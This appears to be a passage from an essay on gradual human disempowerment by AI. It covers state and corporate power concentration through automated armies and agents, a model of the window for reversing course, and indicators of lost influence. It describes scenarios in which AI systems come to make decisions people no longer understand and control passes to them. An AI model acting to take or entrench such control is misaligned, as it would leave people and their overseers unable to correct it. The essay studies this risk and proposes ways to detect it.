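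In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count a loss of influence as existential only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough, because people may be able to take them back. By this standard, no evidence so far shows that permanent disempowerment has begun, but this doesn't show that the harms Narayanan and Kapoor expect would all be reversible.

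### One government or a few companies

Most of the argument so far depends on AI spreading through ordinary firms, but the state may offer a shorter route to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues note that a ruler can't mistreat soldiers and police too badly, because they might overthrow the government or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints, and a ruler would also gain AI officials that don't build up power of their own.

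Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 soldiers to carry it out, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If 20 soldiers can carry out the same order by supervising machines, that chance rises to 82%. Real soldiers influence one another, and a single refusal may not stop an order, but needing fewer people still removes many opportunities to refuse.

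One government could do this while most firms had barely begun to use agents. A survey of businesses wouldn't detect it, even though agents would be doing a large share of some critical work. The ruler would still face human constraints, because the few people who maintained the systems and the foreign suppliers of chips and software would gain influence as soldiers lost it.

A few companies that automated AI research could also gain influence quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that faster research wouldn't make hospitals and factories reorganise any faster, since their case for slow economic change holds however fast AI methods improve. That is a good argument about the economy as a whole, but it is less convincing about political influence, which a company can gain by selling to governments, lobbying them or making itself essential to national defence. Jedlička says the US technology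 industry can already influence policymakers in this way.

Both routes would first move power from many people to a few, which Kulveit and colleagues distinguish from people handing power to AI systems. The difference may not matter much to a citizen who can no longer change the government, but it matters for reversing the change, because a small ruling group can split, lose its resolve or die. If the group came to rely on AI for decisions it no longer understood, power could then pass from the group to AI systems.

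A large and lasting loss of influence in one country therefore does not require typical firms to adopt AI agents. Their adoption matters much more to the claim that people everywhere would lose influence because nobody needed their work. A government with an automated army but an ordinary economy would still need people to run farms, hospitals and power stations, and those people could still stop working.

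### The last chance to reverse course

Gradual disempowerment, unlike an accident, may not have a date. An observer in 2050 could date it to the year when AI first did most paid work, the last election that changed a policy, or the first year in which a government couldn't have dismissed its AI agents. These dates would differ, and people might not notice any of them at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI after someone develops human-level systems, and would then go extinct. Critch placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement, and the ten-year range leaves open when people would lose the ability to change course.

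That date matters most for policy, and it may come before the harm is obvious. Relative disempowerment could coincide with fast growth, low crime and better public services, so the usual measures of success would look good. The time available to respond is:

time to spare = date of the last chance to reverse − date when enough people notice

The table illustrates this with invented thresholds. AI starts out doing 5% of all work, and its share follows a logistic curve. People can force a reversal, for example by striking, only until AI does 60% of the work. The log odds of AI's share rise by 0.5 a year on the fast path and by 0.25 on the slow path.

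| Adoption | AI's share when people notice | Years until they notice | Years until the last chance | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 5.1 | 6.7 | 1.6 years |
| Slow | 40% | 10.2 | 13.4 | 3.2 years |
| Fast | 80% | 8.7 | 6.7 | 2 years too late |
| Slow | 80% | 17.3 | 13.4 | 3.9 years too late |

If people notice early, slower adoption doubles the time they have to respond. A government that needs three years to pass and enforce a law would finish in time only if adoption is slow, and then only barely. If people notice only when AI does 80% of the work, slower adoption postpones the problem without giving them a chance to fix it.

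Nobody knows whether there is a single threshold or where it would be. Countries probably differ, and people who have lost one means of influence may find another. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that proving a loss is permanent takes more evidence than showing it has lasted a long time. A forecaster could therefore be confident that influence had fallen but not know whether people could still regain it.

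### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators that might give earlier warning. Few of them exist yet as regular statistics.

| Indicator | Available today? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income | Yes, every quarter in the US | Falls for many reasons besides AI |
| AI's share of GDP | No standard figure | Can stay low if AI's work is cheap |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI makes | No | People may approve decisions without really making them |
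| AI spending without human supervision | No | Firms may not track it |
| Share of popular culture that AI creates | No overall figure | People and AI often work together |
| Depth of people's relationships with AI | Partly, from studies of chatbot use | Results may apply to only one product |
| Complexity of laws | Partly, by counting length or cross-references | Laws were complex before AI |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | No overall figure | Governments may keep it secret |

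AI's share of GDP would be a better measure than the labour share, because it would separate AI's earnings from other profits, such as those of oil companies and landlords. But it could be misleading because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, automated work tends to become cheap. Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks worth $1 each. AI takes over 80 of them and competition cuts their price to 5 cents each, so they are worth $4 in total. The 20 tasks that people still do are worth $20. AI then does 80% of the tasks but accounts for only 17% of the value.

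The low figure would correctly show that people still earned most of the income, but it would not show how many decisions they had given up. A government worried about consumers' spending power should track AI's share by value, and one worried about who runs companies should track its share of decisions.

It is hard to count how many major corporate decisions AI agents effectively make. If a board approves 98% of an agent's recommendations, the advice may be excellent or the directors may have stopped reading it. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone objects. VentureBeat's survey on unreviewed changes to live systems measures something related, but those changes are mostly technical and rarely major.

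Sienicki and Sienicki's definition depends on whether people could take their influence back, but none of the proposed indicators measures this directly. Governments could test it in their own departments. For example, if agents decided who received housing benefit, the legislature could change the priorities, and an independent team could check by hand whether the agents' decisions changed to match. If the decisions didn't change, or if nobody outside the system could tell, elected officials would already have lost some control, even if the payments still arrived on time.
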